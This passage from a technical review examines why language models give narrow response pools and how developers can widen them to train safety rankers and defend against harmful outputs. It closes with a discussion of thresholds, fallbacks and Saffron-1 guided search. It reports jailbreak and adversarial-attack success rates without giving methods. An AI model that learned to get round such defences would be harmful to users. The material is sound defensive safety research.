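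Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling this collapse an inevitable consequence of the objective, whatever the optimisation algorithm. Once the wrong answers are gone, every split between A and B has the same average reward, so the imbalance comes from the path that gradient ascent takes, not from the objective. A KL penalty would also add a term to the equation that pulls A and B back towards their original ratio. Sinha and colleagues accept that such penalties oppose the collapse, but they don't think penalties remove its cause.

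Two experiments suggest the path training takes does matter. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both and a KL penalty. In all but one run with the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio, so it can't explain why some runs ended up with only 2, but runaway updates could.

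In the other experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained a model to move through a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. If all the routes had stayed equally likely, the first destination would have received 83% of the visits. After training with ordinary GRPO and an entropy bonus, the model went there nearly 100% of the time. When they divided each reward by how often the model reached that destination, visits stayed roughly balanced between the two, which supports their explanation.

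The two accounts are therefore compatible. The optimum itself can be very narrow when rewards differ, and training can still make the responses narrower than the optimum requires when rewards are equal.

Training doesn't always get that far. The RL-Zero models that Karouzos and colleagues studied had no KL penalty, yet they stayed almost as varied as the base model. Their low accuracy suggests they were far from any optimum. The type of reward mattered too. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's semantic diversity, while models rewarded for code that passed its tests kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the KL penalty helps a model recover lost variety, whereas Sinha and colleagues see the penalty as a partial defence against that loss. The RL-Zero results can't settle this, because those models also skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

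### Raters who prefer typical text

Even a perfectly optimised model will be narrow if its training data favours a narrow set of responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters prefer familiar, predictable text. They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that the base model finds likely:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

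Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, so among equally good responses, the common ones become more common, as they would at a lower sampling temperature.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Raters tended to find the more typical response in each pair more helpful, which gave an $\alpha$ of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more helpful and more predictable.

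The effect on long responses is probably much smaller than these estimates suggest. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ would be 6.7, which would turn a 60–40 split between two equally good responses into 94–6. But Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the whole response's total. For a 100-token response, the equivalent $\alpha$ is 100 times smaller, so $\gamma$ is about 1.06 and the split becomes only 61–39.

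They also found that the preferred response in four other preference datasets was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This test didn't control for correctness, so part of the difference may arise because the more likely responses were more often correct. Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove a real bias, because a larger dataset would only measure the same preference more precisely.

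This bias probably affects the style of a model's responses more than their safety. It could make a stock refusal replace an equally safe suggestion, but raters who are looking for harm shouldn't choose a harmful answer just because it reads naturally.

### Demonstrations from a few teachers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses, so a model that learns from a narrow set of examples will give a similarly narrow range of responses. If two teacher models refuse a request every time, a student trained on their responses learns to refuse it every time. If one teacher always refuses and the other refuses 60% of the time, a student trained equally on both will refuse about 80% of the time.

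Karouzos and colleagues think this explains why the Olmo 3 Think line lost most of its semantic diversity during supervised fine-tuning. The 2.3 million fine-tuning examples came from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Diversity fell most, by 78–79%, on questions about contested values and common misconceptions. The Instruct line used several GPT models and other data, and it recovered some of the lost variety. But the two datasets also differ in their tasks and in whether they include written reasoning, so the number of teachers may not be the main cause.

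A model sometimes copies less common examples instead of the most common ones. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) investigates why language models write so many stories about lighthouse keepers named Elias. Only 3.8% of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contain any of the 11 unusual words that mark this kind of story, but those stories have an outsized influence on what the model writes. The name is rare in web text and literature, so a preference for typical text can't easily explain why models use it so often.

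### Refusals that start with the first words

The first few words of a response to a harmful request often determine whether it is safe. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 69% of the requests. When the researchers started the base model's responses with a refusal phrase, this rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

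Safety training changed the models' word probabilities mostly at the start of a response and much less further on. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who write example responses rarely write one that starts harmful and then turns into a refusal. And in reinforcement learning, the reward applies only to responses the model gives. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it produces hardly any harmful text for training to penalise.

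Candidates that open in the same way tend to get the same verdict. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and gives a harmful response in only 0.1% of those cases, compared with 60% after any other opening. About 86% of its harmful responses then come from the 1% of responses that open differently. If all ten candidates in a pool open with a refusal, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them is harmful, however much they differ later on.

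The exact opening words of a response matter less than whether they begin a refusal. In the tests by Howard and colleagues, most responses remained refusals even when a high temperature changed those words. In reasoning models, the reasoning written before the answer can also determine whether the model refuses.

Some safety training methods have a stronger effect deep into a response than others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly standard DPO and a version that trains in stages suppress the tokens of unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for staged training. A model trained in stages should be more likely to recover after starting an unsafe response, which could add safe responses to candidate pools that would otherwise have none.

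A model that has started to give a harmful answer may still represent internally that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that this signal grows stronger as a harmful response gets longer. The signal is much clearer when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the hidden state there, instead of at the last token of the response. SRR reads the last token, so it may be missing this clearer signal.

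### What reliable refusal means for a ranker

If a generator reliably refuses harmful requests, nearly all of its responses to them should be judged safe. This is good because the user gets a safe response without any ranking. But it leaves few unsafe responses for training a ranker, and the same kind of narrowing can make a model fail consistently on other prompts.

The formula for the optimum shows both effects. Suppose the reference model responds safely half the time, $\beta = 0.1$, and all the safe responses to a prompt have one reward and all the unsafe ones another:

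| Reward for safe minus reward for unsafe | Safe rate at the optimum | Pools of ten that are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 96% |
| 0 | 50% | 99.8% |
| −0.5 | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| −1 | 0.005% | 0.05% |

In the first row, a developer would need to sample about 22 million responses to collect 1,000 unsafe ones. In the last row, the reward model wrongly scores harmful responses as good, perhaps because a jailbreak disguises the request. Even a perfect ranker could then find a safe response in only about one pool in 2,200.

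Karouzos and colleagues found a similar effect with factual errors. On TruthfulQA, every model was less accurate when they took the most common of its 16 answers than when they took a single answer, because the samples tended to share the same misconception.

Actual models are less extreme than the cases in the table. In Larsen's tests, most prompts that sometimes got full compliance also got safer responses, so a good ranker could have chosen a safer one. But Larsen used fairly small models and no jailbreaks, so the result may not hold for stronger models or for prompts designed to make a model fail every time.

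Mixed pools are common only in the middle rows of the table, where the reward barely separates safe from unsafe responses. This is consistent with Larsen's finding that verdicts on debatable requests are unstable. A ranker trained on a reliable generator's own responses would therefore learn mostly from borderline cases, although users need it most when an attack gets the generator to do something clearly harmful.

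## Ways to widen the pool, and what to do when it stays narrow

A ranker needs unsafe candidates in training, but in live use they only add risk, so a change in sampling that helps training can do harm in live use. Suppose a generator answers a prompt safely 99% of the time, so 9.6% of pools of ten are mixed, meaning they contain both safe and unsafe responses. If a new sampling method lowers the safe rate to 90%, the share of mixed pools rises to 65%, and a developer gets almost seven times as many useful training lists. In live use, a ranker that picks a safe response in 99% of mixed pools would now return an unsafe one about 0.65% of the time instead of 0.1%.

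The same kind of shift is valuable in live use for a prompt that usually gets a harmful response. Raising the safe rate from 1% to 10% lifts the selection ceiling for ten samples, which is the chance that at least one is safe, from 9.6% to 65%. But most methods for increasing variety are not designed to make either safe or harmful responses more common, and their developers mostly measured wording, meaning and general quality.

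### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature only requires changing a setting, but it does little to change verdicts. In Howard and colleagues' tests, most refusals remained refusals even at a temperature of 2.0. It also makes the text worse, because every token is another chance for a mistake. If each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake, only 5% of 300-token responses contain none.

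Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, tested how such responses work as training data. They sampled four responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 60,000 prompts, picked the best and worst with a reward model, and trained the generator on these pairs with DPO. In one variant they prompted the model repeatedly for a different response instead of raising the temperature. Their own method took half the data from the model and half from an existing dataset with responses from many models:

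| Source of the training responses | Average reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | −9.44 | 26.9% | 60.2 |
| Temperature 2 | −10.56 | 26.8% | 59.4 |
| Temperature 3 | −10.77 | 26.2% | 58.8 |
| Prompting for different responses | −10.75 | 21.4% | 58.3 |
| Half from other models | −3.39 | 29.4% | 63.1 |

Training the model on the responses it gave when prompted for variety lowered its win rate from 24.4% and its benchmark average from 60.9. Changing the temperature had little effect on the win rate, but the average reward and the benchmark scores fell steadily.

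The last row is stronger evidence about quality than about variety, because the other models included GPT-4. Li and Khashabi also filtered the existing dataset in several ways. Keeping the pairs with the highest rewards worked better than keeping the least similar pairs at four of the five sizes they tested.

They did not measure safety. Clumsy responses should harm a ranker less than a generator, because the generator has to imitate them. The bigger concern is that garbled harmful text looks unlike the fluent harmful text a ranker has to detect. In live use, the user sees the loss of quality directly, so a moderately raised temperature is better suited to collecting training data than to selecting responses live.

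### Asking for several answers

Repeated sampling gives the model no information about the responses it has already produced. Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared it with two alternatives. In enumeration, one prompt asks for several answers, which the model writes in a single pass. In iteration, the model writes one answer at a time, and each new prompt includes the earlier answers. They used GSM8K and kept the temperature at 0.6 throughout. These are averages over five Qwen3 models:

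| Measure | Repeated sampling | Enumeration | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answers per problem | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Lexical diversity | 41 | 70 | 65 |
| Diversity of calculation steps | 36 | 61 | 63 |
| Different final answers per problem | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Average accuracy | 91% | 87% | 85% |
| At least one answer correct | 94% | 89% | 89% |

Enumeration and iteration both produced more varied wording and calculations than repeated sampling. For a ranker, though, the selection ceiling in the last row matters most, and repeated sampling had the highest ceiling for all five models. Enumeration returned fewer answers, which may explain part of its lower ceiling, but iteration returned as many as repeated sampling did. Some of the loss could also come from software failing to extract the answers.

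The number of different final answers, the closest equivalent to verdict diversity, rose in only one of the ten comparisons. That was iteration on the 14B model, where accuracy also fell from 94% to 73%. The other models reached the same result in new ways. By analogy, asking for several answers to a harmful request may produce only refusals, each argued differently.

Enumeration may even make verdicts more uniform in models that reason first, because all the answers follow from one chain of reasoning. Later answers in a list also depend on earlier ones, so the formula $1-(1-p)^N$ no longer applies.

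The methods also differ in speed and compute. Repeated samples can run in parallel. Enumeration takes one call and uses less reasoning, but its long output takes longer to generate. Iteration makes its calls one after another, so users wait longest for it. Enumeration and iteration could still be useful for training the ranker, where speed matters less and varied refusals can stop the ranker from relying on a stock phrase.

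#### Verbalized sampling

In verbalized sampling, the model lists several responses and gives a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues introduced the method together with their account of raters' preference for typical text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a prompt for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Software then draws a joke according to the stated probabilities. Because the model only has to describe the distribution, the method avoids the weakness named in the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*.

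A ranker scores every candidate, so the probabilities are unnecessary. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes an implementation that also discards them and collects only the responses, 8 per call for stories and 32 for chat. One model returned too few responses when asked for more than 8. Without a target length, the stories shrank to single sentences. Safety candidates could shrink in the same way, and a one-sentence summary of a harmful answer may be much less harmful than the full version.

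Zhang and colleagues report that the method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as direct prompting, without a loss of factual accuracy or safety. This is reassuring for live use but doesn't show that the method creates mixed pools. If each prompt's rate of safe responses stays the same and the verdicts remain independent, the share of mixed pools also stays the same.

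Quality can fall on newer models. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested a version that asks for unlikely responses. Its average score from a judge was 83.2 on GPT-5-nano and 85.2 on GPT-5.4, compared with 90.6 and 89.7 for direct prompting. *Creative Priming* also proposes an alternative, in which a second model writes several short texts that prime the main model in different directions. This gave less variety on average but scored above direct prompting on all four models tested, and combining the two methods gave the best overall results. The tasks were creative, so the results are weak evidence of how either method affects refusals.

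### Using several generators

Adding a second model to generate candidates helps most when the two models fail on different prompts. Suppose each model always responds harmfully to 20% of a set of attacks and always safely to the rest. If their failures are independent, a pool with candidates from both models lacks a safe response for only 4% of the attacks, but if they fail on the same attacks, it still lacks one for 20%.

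In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much models complement each other on open-ended questions. They had 18 open models each produce 50 answers per question. Their measure, diversity coverage, is the sum of the distinct answers' quality scores divided by the highest total 50 answers could reach.

On 1,000 real user questions, the best single model covered 23.8%. Picking the best model for each question would have covered 33.0%, while picking one at random covered 18.1%. The best single model had just 1 billion parameters and gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50 on the test questions, though their average quality was low.

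Choosing the right model in advance is hard. Liu and colleagues trained a small network, called a router, to predict which model would do best on a question. It reached 26.3%, about a quarter of the possible gain. They did not test it on harmful requests. A router for safety would need different training data, because the model with the most varied answers may be the least safe.

Other models can supply unsafe candidates for training when the main model rarely produces any, provided the ranker can't infer a response's safety label from which model wrote it. In live use, running a second model takes more compute, and a ranker like SRR would also have to pass the second model's responses through the first to get hidden states. If one model is reliably safer on some kind of request, sending those requests straight to it is simpler than ranking responses from both.

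### Training a generator to stay varied

The remaining remedies change the generator itself. They take more work up front, but afterwards ordinary sampling gives more varied responses.

#### Diverse Preference Optimization

Ordinary DPO contrasts the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the same loss but choose the pair differently. For each training prompt, the steps are:

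1. Sample a set of responses and score each with a reward model.
2. Put the responses with scores near the top of the range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A setting $\rho$ controls how wide the groups are. With $\rho = 30\%$ and scores from 0 to 10, the groups contain scores of at least 7 and at most 3.
3. From the high-scoring group, pick the most unusual response as the preferred one.
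4. From the low-scoring group, pick the most typical response as the rejected one.

A response can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains rare words, or if another language model judges it different. For the question about the neighbour's flat, suppose a common refusal scores 9, a rare suggestion to phone the building manager scores 8, common lock-picking instructions score 1 and some rare nonsense scores 0. Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer the refusal to the nonsense, whereas the diverse version would train it to prefer the suggestion to the lock-picking instructions.

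Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Averaged over the three attributes, 24% of the values were unique before training. Ordinary DPO with fresh samples at each step lowered this to 9%, and the diverse version raised it to 54%, with about the same reward score. In a second task, models listed five words for a story with a given title. At $\rho = 30\%$, the diverse version's word lists were 75% more diverse than those after DPO, but the reward was 6.4% lower.

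Adjusting $\rho$ controls the trade-off between variety and reward. When another model turned the word lists into stories, raising $\rho$ from 10% to 50% increased the number of unique words per set of 16 stories from 737 to 921, while the reward fell from 0.163 to 0.153. DPO gave 708 unique words and a reward of 0.164. The method's main extra work is sampling and scoring responses, 100 for each of 5,000 training titles in the word task.

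They did not measure safety. If safety determined the scores, this method would favour rare safe responses and suppress common unsafe ones. That would help live selection, because it could add safe candidates to pools that lack them and give users more than a stock refusal. But it would leave fewer unsafe responses for training a ranker.

#### Soft preference learning

Slocum and colleagues, who blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, propose splitting it into two parts with separate weights. Their method, soft preference learning, maximises

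$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

Here $\alpha$ rewards variety and $\beta$ rewards staying close to the reference model. Ordinary training has $\alpha = \beta$. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

which equals the ordinary optimum raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ therefore acts like a temperature for whole responses. In the earlier example, where $\beta = 0.1$ gave the better response odds of 22,000 to 1, doubling $\alpha$ to 0.2 reduces the odds to about 150 to 1, and setting it to 1 reduces them to 2.7 to 1.

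Soft preference learning applies a temperature to whole responses instead of to each token. This keeps responses in their original order of probability, so the model doesn't drift into text that was very unlikely as a whole. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7B Mistral model with soft preference learning and with DPO, then compared the results on every pairing of three diversity measures with three quality measures. In all nine comparisons, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised temperature. In six, it also beat methods that remove unlikely tokens before each draw.

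The method helped problem-solving only when most attempts failed. On hard GSM8K problems, at least one of 128 attempts succeeded 10% more often than with DPO, and 4% more often than with DPO at a higher temperature. The method needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's success rate with 128. On easy and medium problems, DPO did best. This fits the selection-ceiling formula, in which extra variety matters most when good responses are rare. The hard problems were a subset of 200, so the exact gains are uncertain.

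Slocum and colleagues did not measure safety separately, and the theory gives some reason for caution. If 80% of raters prefer a safe response to an equally likely unsafe one, the optimal model gives the unsafe one about once in 1,000 responses with $\alpha = 0.2$, but once in five with $\alpha = 1$. A developer could use the $\alpha = 1$ model to collect training pools, but should not deploy it and rely on the ranker to catch every mistake.

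#### Mode-conditioned reinforcement learning

A model with a switch for variety would avoid this conflict. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method in which the instruction "You are role 1", or another number up to 6, makes the model answer in a different way. Without a role, the model behaves normally. During training, it answers each prompt once in every role, and each response $y_i$ gets the reward

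$$R_i = \lambda_q Q_i + \lambda_d\, g_i d_i + \text{penalties}$$

$Q_i$ measures quality, and $d_i$ is the embedding distance to the most similar of the other five responses. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the response reaches a minimum quality and 0 otherwise, so a useless response gets no reward for being different. The minimum depends on how well the original model answered the same prompt. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role. GRPO then updates the model.

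The table compares versions of Qwen3 8B without written reasoning. The diversity measures come from open-ended chat prompts, with roles for the mode-conditioned model. The accuracy is an average over seven standard benchmarks without roles:

| Model | Average embedding distance | Vendi score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.13 | 1.8 | 62.9% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 0.27 | 2.9 | 66.2% |
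| Mode-conditioned training | 0.48 | 4.4 | 73.2% |

Over 80% of the gain in accuracy comes from two multiple-choice tests on which the original model scored unusually low, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. Quality also fell on some open-ended tasks. With written reasoning switched on, embedding distance on a test of novelty rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but the quality score dropped from 4.9 to 3.4.

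The gate was essential. In a shorter training run that rewarded only diversity, accuracy with roles fell to 10.7%, compared with 71.6% for the full method. Adding the roles to the original model without training barely increased variety. A run of the shorter length took about a day on four H200 graphics processors.

The evaluation included no safety benchmark, and the paper warns that the method could produce more varied but unsafe outputs. The switch is still attractive for a ranker because developers could use the roles to build training pools and, in live use, add them only when ordinary sampling yields nothing acceptable. Each role should contribute both safe and unsafe training examples, so that its style does not predict the label.

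*PRISM* (2026) presents another way to train a model to vary its responses on demand. The method aims to produce different solutions for reinforcement learning in mathematics and code, which could reduce the number of groups that give no gradient because every response gets the same reward.

### When no candidate is safe

None of these methods guarantees a safe candidate, and a ranking cannot show whether the pool contains one. The ranker's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.3 give the same probabilities as 0.5, 0.4 and −0.7. Ten equally harmful responses each get a probability of 10%, and so do ten equally safe ones. The top score shows only that the response ranked above the others. SRR's cosine scores have fixed limits, but its loss does not train any particular value to mean "safe".

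A pointwise scorer can learn an absolute standard because its training labels apply to single responses. The system can then set a threshold and abstain, returning none of the candidates, if they all score below it. Pointwise scoring may reduce ranking ability only slightly, judging by the pointwise ranker that Zhang and colleagues tested on mathematics.

#### Choosing a threshold

A threshold is easiest to choose if the scores are calibrated, so that about 98% of the responses with a score of 0.98 really are safe. Suppose returning a safe response is worth 1, returning an unsafe one costs 50 and refusing is worth 0. If a response is unsafe with probability $u$, returning it is worthwhile when

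$$(1-u) - 50u > 0$$

which means that $u$ must be below 1/51, or about 2%.

A filter threshold calibrated on ordinary prompts does not stay calibrated under attack. Suppose a filter accepts 95% of safe responses and 5% of unsafe ones. If 99% of responses are safe, only about one accepted response in 1,900 is unsafe. If an attack lowers the safe rate to 1%, 84% of accepted responses are unsafe, even though the filter's error rates have not changed. Developers therefore need to check the threshold on responses to attacks as well as on normal traffic.

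A strict threshold is more practical when there are several candidates. Suppose a stricter setting accepts 80% of safe responses and 0.5% of unsafe ones. With one candidate, the system would reject a safe response a fifth of the time, but with ten safe candidates and independent errors, it would almost never reject them all. If all ten are unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is 4.9%, compared with 40% for the looser setting. Real errors are not independent, though. The filter may reject every answer to a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

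#### A fixed refusal as a fallback

When no candidate passes, the system can sample again or return a prewritten refusal. Sampling again makes sense if safe responses are uncommon but not very rare. If only 1% of responses are safe, the system needs 100 samples on average to get a safe one, and each extra sample is another chance for an unsafe response to pass. Capping the number of attempts before returning the refusal limits both the computation and the risk.

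A fixed refusal can also give a listwise ranker something close to a threshold. The system adds the refusal to every pool and returns another candidate $k$ only if

$$s_k > s_{\text{refusal}} - m$$

for some margin $m$. A constant added to all the scores cancels out of this comparison, so the test works even if the ranker's general level shifts from prompt to prompt. In the earlier example, the trained ranker gave the refusal 0.9, the lawful suggestion 0.8 and the lock-picking steps −0.3. With a margin of 0.2, the suggestion passes and the instructions fail.

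The listwise loss supports this idea because it trains the ranker to give safe responses about equal scores. The idea would fail if the ranker had mainly learned to recognise refusals, because it would then score lawful suggestions far below the refusal and reject them. The developer would still have to set the margin using labelled examples.

When a system has a fallback, the share of safe responses is not enough to measure success, because a system that refuses everything would score 100% on the benchmarks Du and colleagues used. A fair test would also count how often the system refuses harmless requests.

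### Steering the response while the generator writes it

A system can intervene at each step of generation rather than wait for a complete safe response. Suppose a response is safe only if the generator chooses the safer token at five steps in a row, and that token has a 20% probability each time. Then 0.03% of complete samples are safe, so a pool of ten almost never contains one. A method that recognises the safer token at each step could still produce a safe response.

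The obvious way to do this is to score every possible continuation with a process reward model, which judges unfinished responses. This takes a lot of computation, because comparing 20 possible next tokens takes 20 calls to the reward model. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that standard search methods of this kind protected a model less well than best-of-N for the same amount of computation. In one search, doubling the number of continuations explored lowered the attack success rate from 78% to 56%, but used 2.6 times as much computation.

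#### What Saffron-1 scores and how it searches

Saffron-1 replaces these separate calls with a single one. Its reward model reads the response so far and outputs a predicted safety score for every token that could come next. To train it, Qiu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 1B over unfinished responses from an existing dataset, which gave 4 million scores. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to predict these scores one token ahead. For a response with tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the loss at position $j$ is

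$$\left(M(t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})_{t_j} - R(t_1, \dots, t_j)\right)^2$$

where $R$ is Llama Guard's score after token $t_j$ and $M$ is the new model's prediction before it. Most predictions came within 1 point of Llama Guard's score, on a scale from −10 to 10.

The search keeps several unfinished responses at once. At each step:

1. The generator lists the likely next tokens for each unfinished response, leaving out the least probable ones so that the text stays coherent.
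2. The reward model scores all of these tokens with one call per unfinished response.
3. The system rules out tokens that never occurred in the reward model's training data, because their scores would be arbitrary.
4. It keeps the continuations with the highest predicted scores, up to a fixed number called the search width, and repeats the process.

Many of the unfinished responses share the same beginning, so the system stores the computation for that part once and reuses it.

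#### Results and costs

Qiu and colleagues protected Llama 3 8B against an adversarial method that pushes responses towards compliance from the start. They gave every defence the same amount of computation. The table shows attack success rates on two collections of harmful requests:

| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
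| Beam search with a process reward model | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

A wider search also lowered the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, from 82.7% at a width of 1 to 49.7% at 16 and 33.6% at 64. Saffron-1 needed roughly 60 trillion arithmetic operations to reach a rate of about 40%, while the best alternative needed about 190 trillion. This comparison used only a tenth of HEx-PHI, apparently 32 requests, so it is less precise than the table.

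All the responses in these tests were at most 32 tokens long. A longer response has more chances to become harmful, and the search would have to continue through all of it. The method also inherits Llama Guard's mistakes, because its reward model was trained to reproduce Llama Guard's scores. Generators that divide text into tokens differently need separate reward models.

Saffron-1 still depends on the generator because it can choose only among tokens to which the generator gives a reasonably high probability. If none of them leads to a safe continuation, a wider search won't find one. Llama Guard's scores have an absolute meaning, so a developer could still check the finished response against a threshold and use a fixed refusal if it fails.

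Saffron-1's search may preserve more variety among refusals than some safety training does. Qiu and colleagues compared it with a model trained to recover after a harmful opening, and that model began 77% of its responses with the same sentence. In their examples, Saffron-1 varied the wording of its refusals and sometimes directed a person in distress to professional help. They present these examples as case studies and do not measure helpfulness across the whole benchmark.

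Steered responses could also help train a ranker. If the search produces a safe continuation of an opening that normally leads to a harmful one, the two responses differ mainly in what makes one safe and the other harmful. Developers would need to include unsafe responses from the search and safe ones from ordinary sampling, so that a response's source does not predict its label.

Qiu and colleagues point out that their approach protects only closed models. Anyone who can download a generator's weights can run it without the search, and could leave out a safety ranker just as easily.
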